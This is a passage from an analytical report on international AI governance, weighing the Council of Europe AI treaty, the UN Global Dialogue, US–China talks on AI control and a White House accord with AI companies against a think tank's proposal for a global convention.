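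Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote that the European treaty could apply to the development of frontier models, depending on how each country chose to apply it to companies. They counted it among the international efforts they considered insufficient for AI with rapid, transformative effects. The treaty's research exemption makes it weaker on frontier development than their description suggests.

### The case for a treaty of principles

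The treaty's defenders argue that broad principles will last longer than technical rules. In a Council of Europe brochure, Secretary General Alain Berset writes that the law must cover future AI as well as today's and "has to protect people, whatever the technology." A limit on training compute can become outdated in a few years, but a right to challenge an official decision applies equally to a simple scoring program and the newest model.

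GPPi points to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which is still in use after more than two decades and has members well beyond Europe. The comparison is a little generous, because the cybercrime treaty requires parties to criminalize specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system, while the AI convention imposes few duties as definite as that.

A second argument is that the treaty builds on law that courts already apply. It creates no new human rights, so judges can draw on existing law to interpret it. GPPi expects national courts to use the treaty as a benchmark and thinks the European Court of Human Rights may do so indirectly. For someone harmed by an official's use of AI, that could be more useful than a conference resolution on advanced systems.

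The treaty may also help governments that have no AI law yet. Its principles give them a starting point without the burden of copying the EU's detailed rules. The Council of Europe has also developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing a system's effects on human rights, which any state can use. A training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. HUDERIA might spread similar practices even where governments never ratify the treaty, although nothing requires them to apply it to their most controversial systems.

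Critics reply that the exemptions cover the areas where the stakes are highest. Campaigners told the negotiators that most of the danger to human rights comes from how private companies design and use AI. Hoxtell says the treaty has no defined procedure for independent monitoring. He wants the conference to publish national reports and review how each party carries out its duties, but recognises that heavy scrutiny could discourage governments from joining. The first few parties will decide much of this, because the conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year.

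On balance, the defence is convincing for public services but weak for advanced AI. Rights and remedies work after someone has identified a harm and the body responsible for it. They offer much less protection against a system that could cause a catastrophe before anyone could file a complaint.

### A UN meeting without a mandate to negotiate

The Council of Europe's treaty was never likely to become the global convention that CIGI wants. No government from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations, and neither did China. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the broad membership that the treaty lacks. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

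Like the conference of the parties that CIGI proposes, the Dialogue brings governments together regularly and includes countries without AI companies. But it isn't based on a treaty and has no mandate to negotiate one. The General Assembly set it up to discuss cooperation and to "share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

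The first session's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These were that AI could aid development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The four areas do not include a treaty or the common framework for evaluating frontier AI that NYU CIC had proposed as an outcome of the Dialogue.

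The list also gives reason to doubt CIGI's plan to start with safety, where it expects agreement to be easier. None of the four areas specifically concerns weaponisation or loss of control, but delegates did find common ground on unequal access, which CIGI would leave to later protocols. This is partly because the Assembly asked the Dialogue to help close digital divides. Still, if most governments care more about access than about superintelligence, a convention that deals with safety first may have trouble attracting them.

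The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the official body closest to CIGI's proposed scientific commission. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted the panel an hour on the first morning to present its annual report. The panel could advise governments while they negotiate the Safety Protocol, before CIGI's commission exists. But the commission would report to a council with the power to restrict AI systems, and the UN panel has no such council.

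### Guardrails without a text

The United States and China have talked more directly about control, but only with each other. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control".

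That phrase is close to the Safety Protocol's aim of preventing loss of control. But the phrase doesn't define control, name any system or provide for checks, so neither government could show that the other had violated it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

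The incident channel is the most practical part. It slightly resembles the emergency mechanism that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose. The channel lets officials warn each other quickly, but neither side is obliged to act on a warning, and other countries are not included.

For advocates of a strict treaty, the talks could be an early step. Two separate accounts of one conversation are less than the joint declaration that Scher and colleagues would start with, but they show that both leaders were willing to endorse limits in public.

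### An accord with companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the private developers that the Council of Europe's treaty leaves to each government. Companies signed its voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the title does not limit the accord to systems beyond human ability.

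Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027.

CIGI's licensing tier also includes outside checks, and three of the six companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are among the developers that a licensing system would be designed for. The accord can therefore start quickly with some of the companies that matter most. But its commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them could go on building and selling systems that would require a licence under CIGI's proposal. The accord also creates no duties between governments. The auditors might be useful to a later treaty if they developed methods that other countries trusted, though they will start work before the minimum standards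 exist.

### Where could governments negotiate a global convention?

The General Assembly is the most obvious place to negotiate an AI convention. It could set up a negotiating committee by majority vote, as it did for cybercrime in 2019 over the objections of the United States and the EU. The Assembly adopted the resulting convention in December 2024, five years later. On the same timetable, an AI convention started at the Dialogue's session in May 2027 would be ready for signature in 2032.

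The Council of Europe's treaty offers a shorter route in principle, because governments could negotiate a further instrument on advanced AI under it. But the treaty is about human rights and excludes defence, and China could join only if no existing party objected. American officials had partly seen the treaty as a tool in their rivalry with China, which is unlikely to make Beijing more willing to ask for an invitation. A group of middle powers might find this route useful for agreeing common testing rules, but it is poorly suited to bringing the two leading AI powers into the same agreement.

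A convention could also grow out of the US–China dialogue if the two governments settled the main terms and then invited others. This would deal with the hardest disagreement first, but most countries would get a text they had not helped to write. That would conflict with inclusive decision making, one of CIGI's three aims.

Official interest in the subject is not the same as support for the institutes' plans. CIGI's 2025 workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office, for example, did not commit Canada to a framework convention. Similarities between the proposals and government agreements are also weak evidence of influence. The Council of Europe began work on AI regulation in 2019 and finished its text in March 2024, before CIGI published its paper, so the paper cannot have shaped it. The safety teams, incident channel and scientific panel all have precedents in other industries and treaties,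 so governments could have arrived at them without the think tanks.
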